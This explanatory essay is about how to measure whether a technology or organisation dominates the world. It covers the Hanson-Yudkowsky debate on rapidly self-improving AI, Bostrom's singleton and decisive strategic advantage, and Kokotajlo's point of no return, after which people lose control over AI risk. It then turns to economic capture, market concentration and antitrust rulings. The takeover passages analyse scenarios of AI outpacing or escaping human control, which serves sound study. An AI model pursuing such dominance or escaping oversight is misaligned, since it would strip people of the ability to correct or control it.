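# How to measure whether a technology or organisation has come to dominate the world

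## How the question arose: could one toolmaker take over the world?

People say a technology or an organisation has taken over the world when nearly everyone uses it, pays for it, thinks in its terms or has to obey it. They have said this of the steam engine, the East India Company and Microsoft. There is no agreed way to check such a claim, partly because people mean different things by it. The East India Company had an army and ruled territory, while Microsoft supplied the software that ran on most personal computers. A criterion of dominance is the kind of fact (money, use, ideas, force) that someone uses to decide whether a thing dominates the world. A firm can do very well on one criterion and badly on another.

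A fairly exact version of the question came up in November 2008, in a blog debate between Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who studies artificial intelligence (AI) at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the posts; "foom" is their word for very rapid self-improvement. The debate was mainly about whether an AI could improve itself so fast that no one else could keep up, but the opening posts are about an ordinary company.

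### The UberTool plan

Hanson began with the fact that people use tools to make tools. He said that one type of tool "aids" another when people use the first to improve the second. Aid can be circular, as when A aids B, B aids C, and C aids A. When the circle is short and each tool greatly aids the next, the whole set may improve quickly for a while. Hanson called such an episode a storm and thought that storms usually end soon. He counted at most three in human history that had been large and long enough to change the world economy's growth rate by much.

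UberTool Corp, Hanson's imaginary company, has picked out a promising set of tools and plans to spend millions pushing them through a storm of this kind. It may sell a few minor patents along the way, but it keeps its main improvements to itself and uses them to make its own toolmakers more productive. It plans to stay closed until it can burst out and "take over the world", by which Hanson meant that its costs would be so low that it could enter and dominate most industries. He asked his readers to imagine themselves as venture capitalists and consider what would convince them that the plan had even a tiny chance.

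This is an unusual economic test, based on what the company could do next with its costs. Armies, governments and ideas play no part in it, and neither do sales. On the eve of its burst, UberTool would have few customers and little revenue, so its market share would be negligible when it passed Hanson's test.

Yudkowsky answered the investor that UberTool would need something of the same order as animal brains, human brains, farming or industry, and he thought farming set too low a standard. Some readers doubted the set-up. One argued that tool storms have always depended on the outside world for money and feedback, which a closed company gives up. Another argued that even if the plan worked, nobody could enforce a shareholder's rights against UberTool once it was more powerful than every government, so the investor would have to hope that the company was friendly. This is a good objection,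 because it means that a takeover by low costs alone, if it went far enough, would become a question of who can make others comply.

### Did Engelbart's laboratory come close?

The next day Hanson offered the nearest real case he knew, Douglas Engelbart, the inventor of the computer mouse. In a 1962 paper, Engelbart proposed using computers to build a rapidly improving set of tools for human thought. In 1968 his team showed about a thousand computer professionals the mouse, hypertext, email and video conferencing, years before most people had heard of any of them. Hanson acknowledged that Engelbart never suggested his team might take over the world. But the team was skilled, had a long head start on the most powerful invention of its century, and was working on tools that would help it build better tools. Hanson asked what odds an observer should have given the team of taking over the world.

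Hanson concluded two days later that Engelbart's ideas had important legacies, but that his team "didn't come remotely close to displacing much of anything". The team lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and dispersed. Hanson thought it fell short because an effective tool needs thousands of small insights as well as a few key ones, and the small ones usually build up across a large community of makers and users. He meant the case as a warning against expecting a small team of AI minds to do what Engelbart's team could not.

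The standard had changed slightly by then. UberTool was supposed to win by having lower costs, but Hanson now asked whether Engelbart's group had displaced anyone, as farmers displaced hunters and industry displaced farming. This new standard required something that had already happened, while low costs only show what a firm could do.

Yudkowsky replied on 26 November that Engelbart would indeed have failed if he had tried. He meant, more narrowly still, that the team would not have pulled far ahead of the outside world in its own computer technology while selling only services to outsiders. He argued that the team's improvements contributed too little to making further improvements. He borrowed the letter k from nuclear chain reactions, where it describes how much fission each round sets off in the next. If each improvement leads on average to less than one further improvement of the same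 size, k is below 1 and the process dies away.

His example was an optimizing compiler, a program that makes other programs run faster, which someone then runs on itself. Suppose the first pass lets it get 20% more done in the same time. The extra time allows a further gain, but only a fifth as large, and the next is a fifth of that:

0.20 + 0.04 + 0.008 + … = 0.20 / (1 − 0.20) = 0.25

The gain rises from 20% to 24% to 24.8% and never exceeds 25%. Yudkowsky thought the mouse did much worse than this. Cutting and pasting text speeds up typing, but the hard part of writing is finding good sentences and arguments, and a mouse doesn't make that easier.

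Hanson found the estimate hard to believe and asked whether Yudkowsky really thought that an office worker with modern computers was only 10% more productive than one with the tools of 1950. Yudkowsky answered that office work was irrelevant because only the part of the gain that goes into making better tools mattered. The two men could therefore have agreed about office productivity and still disagreed about Engelbart, because Hanson was counting all the extra output and Yudkowsky only the reinvested part.

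In the same post Yudkowsky also wrote that "computer mice did take over the world". This is consistent with the rest of what he said, because he was now judging the device by how widely people use it, not judging the team. The mouse spread slowly and broadly, as he put it, and its effects mixed into ordinary economic growth. Elsewhere he suggested that the investor Warren Buffett had made a better attempt at taking over the world than Engelbart, because Buffett's money had grown faster than the economy for so long.

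Readers added further verdicts:

- One said that Engelbart "pretty much did" produce the UberTool, since the internet, Google and the rest of computing do augment human thought, and nobody could design the next generation of chips without the current one. This reader granted that Engelbart was not alone and proposed to speak of the technology as the winner. The test here is use, together with how much people now depend on it.
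- Another thought that Microsoft had more or less taken over already, and wondered what a film villain could do with a few back doors into Windows. That is a point about potential coercion. The same reader put forward IBM, the electricity companies of the nineteenth century, and AT&T in the days when American law forbade customers to connect another maker's telephone to its network.
- A third considered Google closer than anyone else, because of its internal facilities and processes. Of all the readers' tests this one is nearest to Hanson's original, a private advantage in tools that a company keeps to itself.
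- A fourth denied that computers had taken over anything, on the ground that all the silicon chips in the world weigh a tiny fraction of what its human brains weigh.

These were passing remarks, mostly without figures, so they are poor evidence about Microsoft or Google and better evidence of how people use the phrase. The speakers differed over which part of the history of the mouse and Windows counts as a takeover, but none of them disputed the history itself.

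On 27 November Yudkowsky set a much stricter test than any of these. He argued that even the first group to build microscopic factories able to copy themselves would also need fusion weapons, some means of surveillance, or another way "to actually govern". By that standard, no person, group or country had turned a lead in computers into control of the world, and there had been no equivalent in computing of the short period when only the United States had the atomic bomb.

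### Having the means and using them

Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, supplied the terms that later writers use to discuss this strict kind of dominance. In *What is a Singleton?* (2005), he defined a singleton as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. This agency can prevent any threat, internal or external, to its existence and supremacy, and it effectively controls the major features of its domain, including taxation and the allocation of territory.

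A world dictatorship would count as a singleton, and so might a democratic world republic, a superintelligent machine, or even a moral code that everyone follows and enforces. A singleton can contain a great variety of people pursuing their own goals, and they might hardly notice it from day to day. For Bostrom, all singletons share the ability to solve global coordination problems such as arms races.

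The term "decisive strategic advantage" comes from Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) and means a lead, in technology and other things, large enough for complete world domination. In *Superintelligence 7*, a summary for a reading group on the book, Katja Grace (2014) separated the question of whether some project will gain such an advantage from the question of whether it will then use it to form a singleton. UberTool might never gain the advantage. In the discussion under Grace's summary, the AI researcher Paul Christiano thought an economically dominant firm was significantly more likely to have many of its productive assets confiscated by force than to start stealing the world's resources without serious repercussions. If others could still seize the firm's assets, costs low enough to dominate most industries would not give it a decisive strategic advantage.

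The usual example of a state that had the means to take over the world but did not use them is the United States during its nuclear monopoly of 1945 to 1949. Dialogue Review's *Superintelligent takeover*, a magazine article based on Bostrom's chapter, describes two courses open to the United States. It could have built up its arsenal and threatened or carried out a first strike on the Soviet Union, or it could have used the monopoly to bring about a world government by agreement. It tried a version of the peaceful course in 1946 with the Baruch plan, which would have put nuclear technology under an international agency and removed the veto over nuclear matters in the UN Security Council. Stalin saw that the other members could outvote him, and the plan collapsed. According to the article, the United States held back from a first strike because of ordinary human limits: states fear losses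 more than they value gains, a ruling coalition can split, and the loss of life and the expense would have been enormous.

It is less certain that the United States had the means. A member of the reading group pointed out that the Soviet Union lost a very large part of its territory, much of its army and most of its manufacturing in 1941 and 1942, and recovered. Losing a few cities might not have broken it. If that is right, the United States held back from a gamble rather than declining to rule the world.

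The blogger Pimpale, in *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage*, argues against separating the means to dominate from the willingness to use them, because an option an actor would never take can hardly count as an advantage. Pimpale therefore includes "plausible political will" in the definition, so that an actor has a decisive strategic advantage if it could and plausibly would stop everyone else from developing stronger technology than its own while continuing to develop its own. Pimpale accepts that the same weapon may then be decisive for one owner and useless to another. A disease that killed 99% of humanity, for example, might suit a terrorist group, but no democracy could consider using it.

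This is probably the better definition for predicting what an actor will do. It is awkward for measuring dominance, because an outsider can count warheads or compare costs but can only guess whether an actor is willing to use its advantage, and a change of government could end a country's dominance overnight without altering anything it owns. It seems safer to measure an actor's means first and then ask whether it would use them. Declining to use an advantage may also be sensible. Grace observes that a lone inventor of writing should probably not have hoarded it to seek power, even though it must have looked like a promising tool for self-improvement.

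### Four choices behind any measure

Most of the 2008 disagreement disappears once each speaker states what they are judging and which domain, criterion and threshold they are using.

The discussion shifted between the mouse, Engelbart, his laboratory and computing as a whole, which should be judged separately. The distinction matters most when the answer for a product differs from the answer for its owner. Grace gives the example of a company that sells versions of its AI to many organisations, each modified for the buyer's goals. In some sense that AI has taken over the world, but its copies act on behalf of much of society and do not form a strategic unit, meaning a set of people or machines that acts as one agent with common aims.

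The domain may be the whole world, or one industry, country or period. AT&T's domain was telephones in the United States. *Decisive strategic advantage*, a wiki entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, says that technology sufficient to dominate the world in the year 1000 might not be sufficient today. "The world" also needs a boundary. Bostrom would not count a government of the whole Earth as a singleton if independent space colonies were within reach.

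As for the criterion, five kinds of fact cover nearly everything that people mean:

- Economic capture is the part of the value created by an innovation that its originator or owner keeps.
- Hold over markets and suppliers is the share of a market that one supplier has, together with how hard its customers would find it to replace.
- Breadth of use is how many people, firms and countries use a technology, and what they would lose without it.
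- The lasting influence of ideas is how much later thought and work goes back to an originator and would not have come about anyway.
- Physical or coercive control is the ability to make others comply against their will, by force or by threat.

The threshold is the level on a criterion above which something counts as dominant. Hanson set his threshold at a majority of industries, and Bostrom set his at complete domination of the world. The readers who named Microsoft and Google gave no threshold, so nobody could have proved them wrong.

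## Economic capture: how much of the gain the innovator keeps

Hanson imagined UberTool winning because its costs would be lower than anyone else's. Lower costs do not always make a firm rich, though. Competitors may copy the method and push the price down, and then customers get most of the saving. The capture ratio compares what the innovator keeps with the social surplus, which is the total gain to buyers and sellers together, after costs:

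capture ratio = innovator's extra profit / social surplus

Extra profit means whatever the innovator earns beyond what it would have earned without the innovation.

Suppose a part costs $10 to make and competition keeps its price at $10. One firm invents a machine that cuts the cost to $6. Rivals soon build machines nearly as good, which pushes the price down to $6.20. If the firm sells a million parts, its customers save $3.80 on each, or $3.8 million in all, and the firm makes 20 cents on each, or $0.2 million. The total gain is $4 million, so the capture ratio is 0.2 / 4, or 5%. If the rivals had been unable to copy the machine, the firm could have charged $9.99 and kept almost all of the gain, even though the machine would have been no more useful.

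The example leaves out the extra buyers that a lower price usually brings in, who make the surplus larger. It also leaves out the cost of inventing the machine. If that cost was $0.3 million, the firm ends up $0.1 million poorer while society as a whole is $3.7 million richer, and the ratio is negative.

Economic capture is a useful criterion of dominance only if we know the amount the innovator keeps as well as its share of the gain. A firm that keeps 90% of a $1 million gain has $900,000, which is far too little to suggest world dominance, while a firm that keeps 2% of a $1 trillion gain has $20 billion.

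### Nordhaus's estimate for the American economy

William Nordhaus, an economist at Yale, estimated the ratio for most of the American economy in *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy* (2004). Schumpeterian profits are those a firm makes by keeping some of the return from its innovations. They are named after Joseph Schumpeter, who argued that firms innovate in the hope of a temporary monopoly.

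In Nordhaus's model, an innovation lowers the cost of making something, and the innovator at first keeps a fraction α of the saving as profit. In the example above, α is 5%. Patents then expire, rivals catch up and newer methods arrive, so the innovator's margin shrinks by a rate λ each year. The saving itself lasts, and more and more of it goes to buyers. To compare the two streams over time, one discounts later years at some rate d. If sales stay constant, the simplest version of the sum is:

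capture ratio = α × d / (d + λ)

Nordhaus estimated these quantities from data on American nonfarm businesses from 1948 to 2001. If innovators kept most of the value they created, profits should have risen strongly when productivity grew fast, and prices should have fallen by much less than costs. He found only a weak effect. He put α at about 7% and λ at about 20% a year, and concluded that innovators kept about 2.2% of the social surplus.

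A discount rate of 9% in the simple formula gives the same answer, since 0.07 × 0.09 / 0.29 is about 0.022. A rate of 3% would reduce the share to only 0.9%, because buyers' gains come later and a low rate gives them more weight. The exact percentage therefore depends partly on the choice of discount rate. The conclusion that innovators keep little is more robust, because the share cannot exceed α at any discount rate.

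*Schumpeterian Profits and the Alchemist Fallacy* (Nordhaus, 2005) extended the estimate to major industries and again found that innovators kept only a very small fraction of the gain. The alchemist in the title expects to get rich by turning lead into gold and forgets that gold would then become cheap. *Who Gains from Innovation?* (National Bureau of Economic Research) applied the same reasoning to the internet companies of the late 1990s, whose investors may have overestimated how much of the gain those companies could keep.

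The 2.2% is an average over all productivity growth, including growth from better management and many small improvements that nobody patented or tried to own, so a particular inventor may have kept far more. The estimate counts profits but not high salaries, through which employees may receive part of the gain from a successful innovation. Productivity statistics also miss much of the value of entirely new goods. Including it would have made the surplus larger and the innovators' share probably smaller. Nordhaus's data end in 2001, before most of the growth of search engines and social networks. Their owners may find it easier to keep rivals out than a typical manufacturer did, so it would be a mistake to apply his average to Google without checking.

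### Why others often take the profit

Some innovators make a fortune and others go out of business, a difference that an average can't explain. David Teece, an economist at Berkeley, gave the best-known explanation in a 1986 article, which he revised as *Capturing Value From Technological Innovation*. His leading case is the CAT scanner, which produces cross-sectional images of the body. The British company EMI developed it from the work of its engineer Godfrey Hounsfield and began selling it in the United States in 1973. Within six years EMI had lost its market lead, and by the eighth year it had left the business to later entrants.

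Teece begins with how easily others can copy an innovation. Coca-Cola can sell its drink without revealing the formula for the syrup. The simplex algorithm, a method for finding the best use of limited resources, is almost impossible to protect once published. Teece thinks most innovations are closer to the algorithm. Competitors can invent their way around many patents at modest cost, and trade secrets help only when a firm can sell the product without revealing the method.

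Timing also affects how much the innovator keeps. A new industry usually starts with several competing designs and later settles on one, as car makers did with the petrol engine and airlines with the Douglas DC-3. If copying is easy, a follower can modify the innovator's basic idea and produce the version that becomes standard. De Havilland put the first jet airliner, the Comet, into service in 1952, six years before Boeing's 707, but the design had technical and commercial flaws, and the company had already committed to producing it.

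Once a design has become standard, firms compete mainly on price, and the profit tends to go to whoever owns the other things needed to make and sell the product. These complementary assets, as Teece calls them, include factories, distribution, repair services and software. An innovator can easily hire general-purpose assets, but the owner of a specialised asset can demand a large part of the profit or use the asset to sell an imitation. Royal Crown, a small drinks company, was the first to sell cola in a can and the first to sell a diet cola, but Coca-Cola and Pepsi followed almost immediately, and Royal Crown gained no significant advantage from either.

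Several of Teece's examples come from computing. Xerox failed in office computers, while Apple succeeded with the Macintosh, which used many of Xerox's main ideas, including the mouse and icons. IBM's personal computer of 1981 contained nothing very advanced, yet IBM had shipped more than 500,000 by the end of 1984. Teece thought IBM might have permanently overtaken Apple, but IBM sold its personal computer business in 2005. A firm that captures the profit from someone else's innovation may not keep it either.

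Some innovators keep control of their technology. Universal Oil Products developed refining processes and made its living by licensing them. In petrochemicals, a licensee often depends on the innovator for the right catalyst and cannot work out how to make it just by analysing a sample. If the licensee breaks the contract, the innovator can stop supplying the catalyst, which may force the plant to close. In such cases the innovator profits because its customers depend on it, and dependence is a different criterion of dominance from economic capture.

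Teece's account rests mostly on well-chosen cases, and it is easier to identify the crucial asset afterwards than beforehand. Still, the account fits Nordhaus's low average and explains why being first is poor evidence of economic dominance.

### What users gain from generative AI

Economists have recently made a similar comparison for chatbots and other generative AI tools, many of which people use for free. Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026), in *What is Generative AI Worth?*, surveyed about 1,900 American users in March 2026. They asked each person whether he or she would give up all such tools for a month in return for a sum of money, which they picked at random from seven amounts between $1 and $500. The share of people who refused at each amount gives a demand curve, and the area under it is the average value of a month's access. That came to $124.50. The yearly gain to American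 users is then:

$124.50 × 115.3 million users × 12 months = $172 billion

The same method had given $116 billion in July 2025. Nguyen's *What is generative AI worth?*, a web page that tracks the estimate, gives $183 billion for July 2026. The rise since March came from new users, because the average value per user fell slightly.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared the $172 billion gain with the approximately $14.2 billion that consumers worldwide paid the main suppliers in 2025. On those figures, the suppliers received less than 8% of the combined total. Collis made the same comparison for 2024, using a gain of $97 billion to American users and $7 billion of American revenue, and concluded that about 93% of the benefit went to consumers.

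These percentages are not capture ratios like Nordhaus's, because they measure revenue rather than profit, and a company can receive 8% of the total and still lose money. The $14.2 billion covers the whole world while the $172 billion covers only the United States, which makes the suppliers' share look too large. On the other hand, the $14.2 billion is for 2025 while the survey is from 2026, and it leaves out what businesses pay, both of which make the share look too small. *What AI is actually worth*, a post by the blogger stevenc81, argues that revenue has caught up fast since the 2024 comparison.

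The bigger difficulty is that the estimate relies on an average. The median user wanted only about $11 to give up the tools for a month. Multiplying that by the number of users gives roughly $16 billion a year, close to what the suppliers earned from consumers. A total does require the mean, because a person who really needs $400 in compensation gains more than one who needs $4. But this mean depends heavily on the 12% of respondents who refused even $500, and the offers they refused were hypothetical. After several corrections, stevenc81 estimates about $25 billion a year, with a range from $5 billion to $60 billion. Users would still gain more than the suppliers earned from consumers at $25 billion, though no longer twelve times as much, and would gain less at $5 billion.

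Brynjolfsson and colleagues cap each person's value at $500 and ask about only one month, so their figure could equally be too low. They also leave out harms to other people and gains at work that users do not notice. In the International Monetary Fund working paper *Aggregate Gains from AI and Their Distribution*, Fan and Nguyen (2026) take a wider measure and value the working time that AI now saves worldwide at $2.7 trillion a year. That figure is the cost of the labour, and an hour saved is worth an hour's wage only if somebody uses it for something useful.

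Users had probably received most of the gain by early 2026, but the survey can't support a precise estimate of their share. Suppliers might find it hard to take more. The average respondent used 2.6 different products, and users of ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude placed similar values on access, which suggests that people may regard the tools as close substitutes. If so, no supplier can raise its price very far, as Teece would expect.

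### How large are the largest firms?

A firm that keeps a small share of an enormous gain can still be huge, so people who worry about corporate power usually look at size, often by comparing a company's sales with a country's gross domestic product (GDP). In July 2026, for example, Fortune (2026) reported that the 500 largest companies had revenues of $43.1 trillion, which it called "two-thirds of the world's GDP", and described an unprecedented consolidation of power at the top. On the page for the list, Fortune called the same sum "more than one-third". World GDP is about $110 trillion, which makes the share 39%, so the second description is correct, although readers are likely to misunderstand what either share means.

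Adding up firms' sales counts the same work several times. Suppose a steelmaker sells $100 million of wire to a tyre company, which sells $400 million of tyres to a car company, which sells $1,000 million of cars. Their sales total $1,500 million, but the country has produced only $1,000 million of cars. GDP avoids this by counting each firm's value added, which is its sales minus what it bought from other firms. If the steelmaker bought nothing, the three firms added $100 million, $300 million and $600 million, which total the value of the cars.

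In *How Big Are the Big Multinational Companies?*, De Grauwe and Camerman (2002) measured companies by value added instead of sales to test a popular claim that 51 of the world's 100 largest economies were corporations. For five large industrial firms, including General Motors and Shell, they calculated value added as the sum of wages, depreciation and profit before tax, and found that it averaged 25% of sales. They applied that percentage to other industrial firms and 35% to service firms. The number of corporations in the top 100 fell from 51 to 37, and only two were in the top 50, Wal-Mart at 44th and Exxon at 48th. The 50 largest companies together produced 4.5% as much as the 50 largest countries.

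De Grauwe and Camerman admitted that extrapolating from a few firms' accounts to the whole list was "rather crude". In *Factoid watch*, the economist John Quiggin (2003) accepted the correction in principle but was surprised that value added came out so low. Some companies are still large after the correction, and in De Grauwe and Camerman's table Wal-Mart is larger than Pakistan or Peru. Greene (1983) had already made a similar adjustment in *A Note on Relevant Comparisons of Corporations and Countries* and still found that some firms were comparable to nation states.

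In *Extreme power concentration* (2025), Rose Hadshar observes that "no company earns as much as 1%" of world GDP. A footnote gives the example of Walmart, then the largest company by sales, whose revenue of $680 billion was 0.6% of a world GDP of $110 trillion. Amazon has since overtaken Walmart, with sales of $717 billion in 2025 (Angel One, *Amazon Leads Global Rankings as World's Largest Company by Annual Sales*, 2026). That is still only 0.65% of the same GDP figure.

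Hadshar's statement is therefore still true, and she could have made it more strongly, because her footnote uses sales, which overstate a company's share of world output. If Amazon's value added is between 25% and 35% of its sales, its share is about 0.2%. To reach 1%, it would need value added of $1.1 trillion, which is more than its total sales. For all 500 companies on Fortune's list, the same percentages give between 10% and 14% of world output. These figures are rough because they use ratios from 2000 and companies have changed since then, but no plausible ratio would bring one firm close to 1%.

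Rising sales don't prove that a company's weight in the world economy is growing, because the world economy grows too. De Grauwe and Camerman found that the 50 largest industrial companies grew slightly more slowly than world GDP between 1980 and 2000.

### Why stock market value is a forecast

Stock market value, the price of one share multiplied by the number of shares, gives much larger numbers. Journalists often compare it with a country's GDP, although the two are different kinds of quantity. GDP is what a country produces in one year, while the price of a share depends on all the profits that investors expect in the future.

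Suppose a company makes a profit of $10 billion a year. If investors expect the same profit forever and want a return of 5%, they will value the company at 10 / 0.05, or $200 billion. If they come to expect profits to grow by 2% a year, the value rises to 10 / (0.05 − 0.02), or $333 billion. The company has gained $133 billion in value without selling more or acquiring any new assets. It could lose that gain just as quickly, as happened with internet shares after 2000.

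A company with a high valuation can buy other firms with its own shares, and its founders can borrow against theirs. But the founders could not sell all their shares at today's price, because trying to would drive the price down. The valuation is best read as investors' guess about how much of the gain the company will capture. It does not show that the company already dominates the world economy, because it includes profits that the company has not made yet and may never make.

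### Could power change hands before output does?

Daniel Kokotajlo raises a different objection to economic measures in *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* (2020). He thinks the "point of no return", when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risks from AI, is a more important date than when world GDP begins to grow much faster, which others use to date the arrival of very powerful AI. He also thinks the point of no return could easily come first.

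Kokotajlo argues that faster growth and a loss of control would both result from what AI systems can do, but that they might need different abilities and take different lengths of time. A single system that costs $1 million a day to run could be worth the money as a political faction's secret strategist but far too expensive to replace ordinary workers. Speeding up the whole economy means designing products, building factories and competing with established firms. Wars and political struggles can be quicker. Cortés, for example, conquered Mexico in only two years. States might also keep their best AI to themselves, in which case little of it would show up in sales.

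His historical case is European expansion. By 1700 European powers ruled most of the Americas, the Philippines and the East Indies, and their ships dominated the oceans. Historians usually date the industrial revolution from about 1760, and world output did not accelerate strongly until around 1850. Anyone watching world GDP for signs of Europe's takeover would have seen them more than a century late.

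Readers disputed parts of this. One used population figures to argue that growth was already speeding up by 1700, and thought figures for individual countries would be more reliable. Kokotajlo agreed that the GDP of the most advanced countries is a better measure than world GDP, but thought most of his argument still held. Paul Christiano still expected output to accelerate first. According to Kokotajlo, Christiano's reason was that companies will develop AI products quickly enough to use them across the economy before much better versions exist. Another reader supported Kokotajlo with evidence from a textbook by the economists Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt. New technologies such as the steam engine and the computer can reduce output at first, because firms have to pay to reorganise their work.

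Kokotajlo mainly criticises growth in total output as a measure, whereas a measure of dominance would look at one party's share of the total. A share is somewhat better because it can rise while the total stays the same. It would still have lagged in Mexico, where Spain had to conquer before it could collect wealth. Economic capture can be a result of coercive control as well as a source of it, and when it is a result, it rises only after control has changed hands.

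The defence of economic measures is that output pays for most other kinds of power. Armies, ships, laboratories and political campaigns all cost money, and a party that takes control without a large economy may struggle to keep that control. Earlier work by the political scientist Michael Beckley, reported in The Wilson Quarterly (2010), offers some evidence. He found that differences in GDP per person accounted for military strength, and once he controlled for these, democracy and Western culture explained little. He treated the American defeat in Vietnam as an exception.

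Beckley (2018), in *The power of nations*, subtracts from a country's GDP what it must spend on policing, protecting and serving its own people. He finds that the remainder predicts the outcomes of wars and disputes between great powers over the past 200 years better than gross figures such as total GDP do. A poor country with a huge population may produce a great deal but have little left over.

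This also suggests a stricter way to measure companies. Most of a firm's value added goes on wages and replacing worn-out equipment, and the firm can't easily divert that money. Profit is closer to what it could spend on gaining power. All 500 companies on Fortune's list together made about $3.4 trillion in profit in 2025, or 3% of world GDP, and they would have had to act together to use it for a single purpose.

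## Market share and dependence on one supplier

A company can be tiny relative to the world economy and still be very hard to do without. ASML, a Dutch firm, is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced computer chips, but its sales are well under 0.1% of world GDP, so no measure of size would pick it out. Competition authorities and courts look instead at a seller's market share and at whether its customers could buy elsewhere.

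### Drawing the boundary of a market

Calculating market share requires first deciding which products compete with each other. Regulators often imagine that one company sells every product in a group and ask whether it could profitably raise the price by about 5%. If the increase would be unprofitable because too many customers would switch to products outside the group, the group is too narrow, so the regulators add the closest substitute and repeat the test.

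How the market is defined can determine whether a company appears dominant. In 1956 the US Supreme Court considered whether the chemical company DuPont had a monopoly of cellophane. DuPont made almost 75% of the cellophane sold in the United States, but cellophane was less than 20% of all flexible wrapping material. The court chose the wider market and found no monopoly. Economists have criticised this reasoning ever since, because a monopolist raises its price until customers are about to switch to other products, and at that price even poor substitutes can seem close. The test should start from the price that competition would have produced, but that price cannot be observed.

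Market concentration also depends on the size of the area measured. A study by Rossi-Hansberg and colleagues, cited by Akimitsu (2026) in *Artificial Intelligence*, found that American product markets became more concentrated nationally between 1990 and 2014 but less concentrated locally. Both can happen at once when a national chain opens a branch in a town that had only one shop.

### The concentration index and the mark-up

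The concentration index (HHI) is the sum of the squared market shares of all the suppliers:

HHI = s₁² + s₂² + s₃² + …

The Herfindahl-Hirschman index is the sum of the squares of firms' market shares. Three firms with 50%, 30% and 20% of a market give an index of 0.25 + 0.09 + 0.04 = 0.38. Dividing 1 by the index gives the number of equal-sized firms that would produce the same figure, here about 2.6. American authorities multiply the index by 10,000 and treat a market as highly concentrated above 1,800. That is 0.18 on this scale, equivalent to between five and six equal-sized firms. Until 2023 the threshold was 0.25.

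A high index does not show why a market is concentrated. One firm may have won its customers by making a better product, and two large firms may undercut each other constantly. Economists therefore also look at prices. In 1934 Abba Lerner proposed measuring a firm's market power by how far its price exceeds its marginal cost, which is the cost of making one more unit:

Lerner index = (price − marginal cost) / price

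In the capture ratio example, the index for the $6 part is 0.03 (0.2 / 6.2) when rivals hold the price at $6.20, and 0.40 when the maker can charge $9.99.

A simple model connects the two indices. Suppose firms compete by choosing how much to produce, and buyers cut their purchases by ε% when the price rises by 1%. If a firm with market share s produces 1% more, total output rises by s%, which pushes the price down by s/ε%. The firm gains its margin on the extra units but loses a little on every unit it sells. It stops expanding when the two effects balance, which happens when its Lerner index equals s/ε. Averaging over all firms, weighted by their shares, gives:

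average Lerner index = HHI / ε

With an HHI of 0.38 and ε of 2, the average margin is 19% of the price. The result depends heavily on how firms compete. Two identical firms that compete only on price could drive the margin to zero even though the HHI is 0.5.

Marginal cost is also hard to measure. An extra copy of a program costs almost nothing to make, so a software company has a Lerner index near 1 even if it barely covers its programmers' salaries. When a product is free, the formula divides by zero. Akimitsu cites an estimate by De Loecker and colleagues that average American mark-ups rose from 21% above marginal cost in 1980 to 61%, equivalent to a rise in the Lerner index from 0.17 to 0.38. Akimitsu also notes the economist Chad Syverson's warning that such estimates from company accounts require strong assumptions.

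### What courts have counted as dominance

In *United Brands* (1978), the European Court of Justice defined a dominant position as economic strength that lets a firm prevent effective competition and behave largely independently of its competitors, customers and consumers. United Brands sold Chiquita bananas and had 40% to 45% of the banana market in the countries concerned. It argued that bananas compete with other fresh fruit, but the court thought that very young, old and sick people had few alternatives. The court found the company dominant with less than half the market because its nearest competitor was several times smaller and because it owned plantations, ships and a famous brand. The court also held that United Brands had abused its position by cutting off supplies to a Danish distributor, Olesen, which had helped to advertise a rival's bananas.

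In *AKZO* (1991), the court gave market share more weight by ruling that a firm with 50% of a market over a long period is dominant unless there are exceptional circumstances. In practice, the firm has to explain why it isn't dominant. AKZO, a Dutch chemicals company, had threatened a small British competitor with ruinously low prices unless it stopped selling to plastics makers.

Dominance is legal in Europe and the United States. A firm breaks the law only if it abuses its position or uses improper means to get or keep it, so judges usually consider dominance together with particular conduct.

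In November 1999 Judge Thomas Penfield Jackson found that Microsoft had supplied more than 90% of operating systems for Intel-compatible personal computers in every year of the previous decade, and at least 95% in the last couple of years. Its share would still have been above 80% if Apple's computers were included. He thought the share would last because people wanted the system with the most programs, and programmers wrote for the system with the most users. Jackson also had evidence from a Microsoft study, which found that the company could charge $49 for an upgrade to Windows 98 but that $89 would bring in the most revenue. Microsoft chose $89 without considering what competitors charged. An appeals court upheld the finding of monopoly in 2001, though it cancelled Jackson's order to split the company.

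In August 2024, Judge Amit Mehta ruled that Google had illegally protected its position in search by paying phone makers and browser companies to make it the default search engine. It paid them more than $26 billion in 2021. Google handled about 90% of general web searches in the United States and almost 95% of those on phones, while Microsoft's Bing had about 6%. People don't pay to search, so Mehta could not ask whether Google charged them too much. Instead, he cited a 2020 Google study that found the company would not lose search revenue if it made its results significantly worse.

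The same ruling shows how much a finding of monopoly depends on how the market is defined. Mehta found that Google had a monopoly in text advertisements on general search engines, where its share was about 88%. Google also had about three-quarters of a wider market that included advertisements in searches on shopping sites such as Amazon, but he found no monopoly there because competitors had been able to enter.

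In September 2025 Mehta banned exclusive contracts and ordered Google to share some search data with competitors, but he let it keep paying for default placement and did not make it sell its Chrome browser. These remedies run for six years, according to PPC Land's *Google asks appeals court to throw out its entire search monopoly loss*, which also reports that in May 2026 Google asked the appeals court to reverse the ruling that it had illegally maintained a monopoly. The government appealed too. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Final Response Brief and Opening Brief on Cross-Appeal* (21 October 2026) defends the finding of two monopolies and argues that Mehta was wrong to reject a ban on the payments. The court had not scheduled oral argument by then, but both sides had asked to argue the case as soon as 9 December, according to Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search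 Appeal*.

### Two very different figures for AI chips

Nvidia designs most of the specialised processors used to train and run AI systems. *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration* (Stead and Hobbs) puts Nvidia's share of the market by value at 83% in the first quarter of 2026. The index is therefore between 0.69 (0.83², if the other sellers are all very small) and 0.72 (if a single competitor has the remaining 17%). Yet *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) puts the index for AI computing and hardware at 0.054, which would normally mean a market as concentrated as one with about 18 equal firms.

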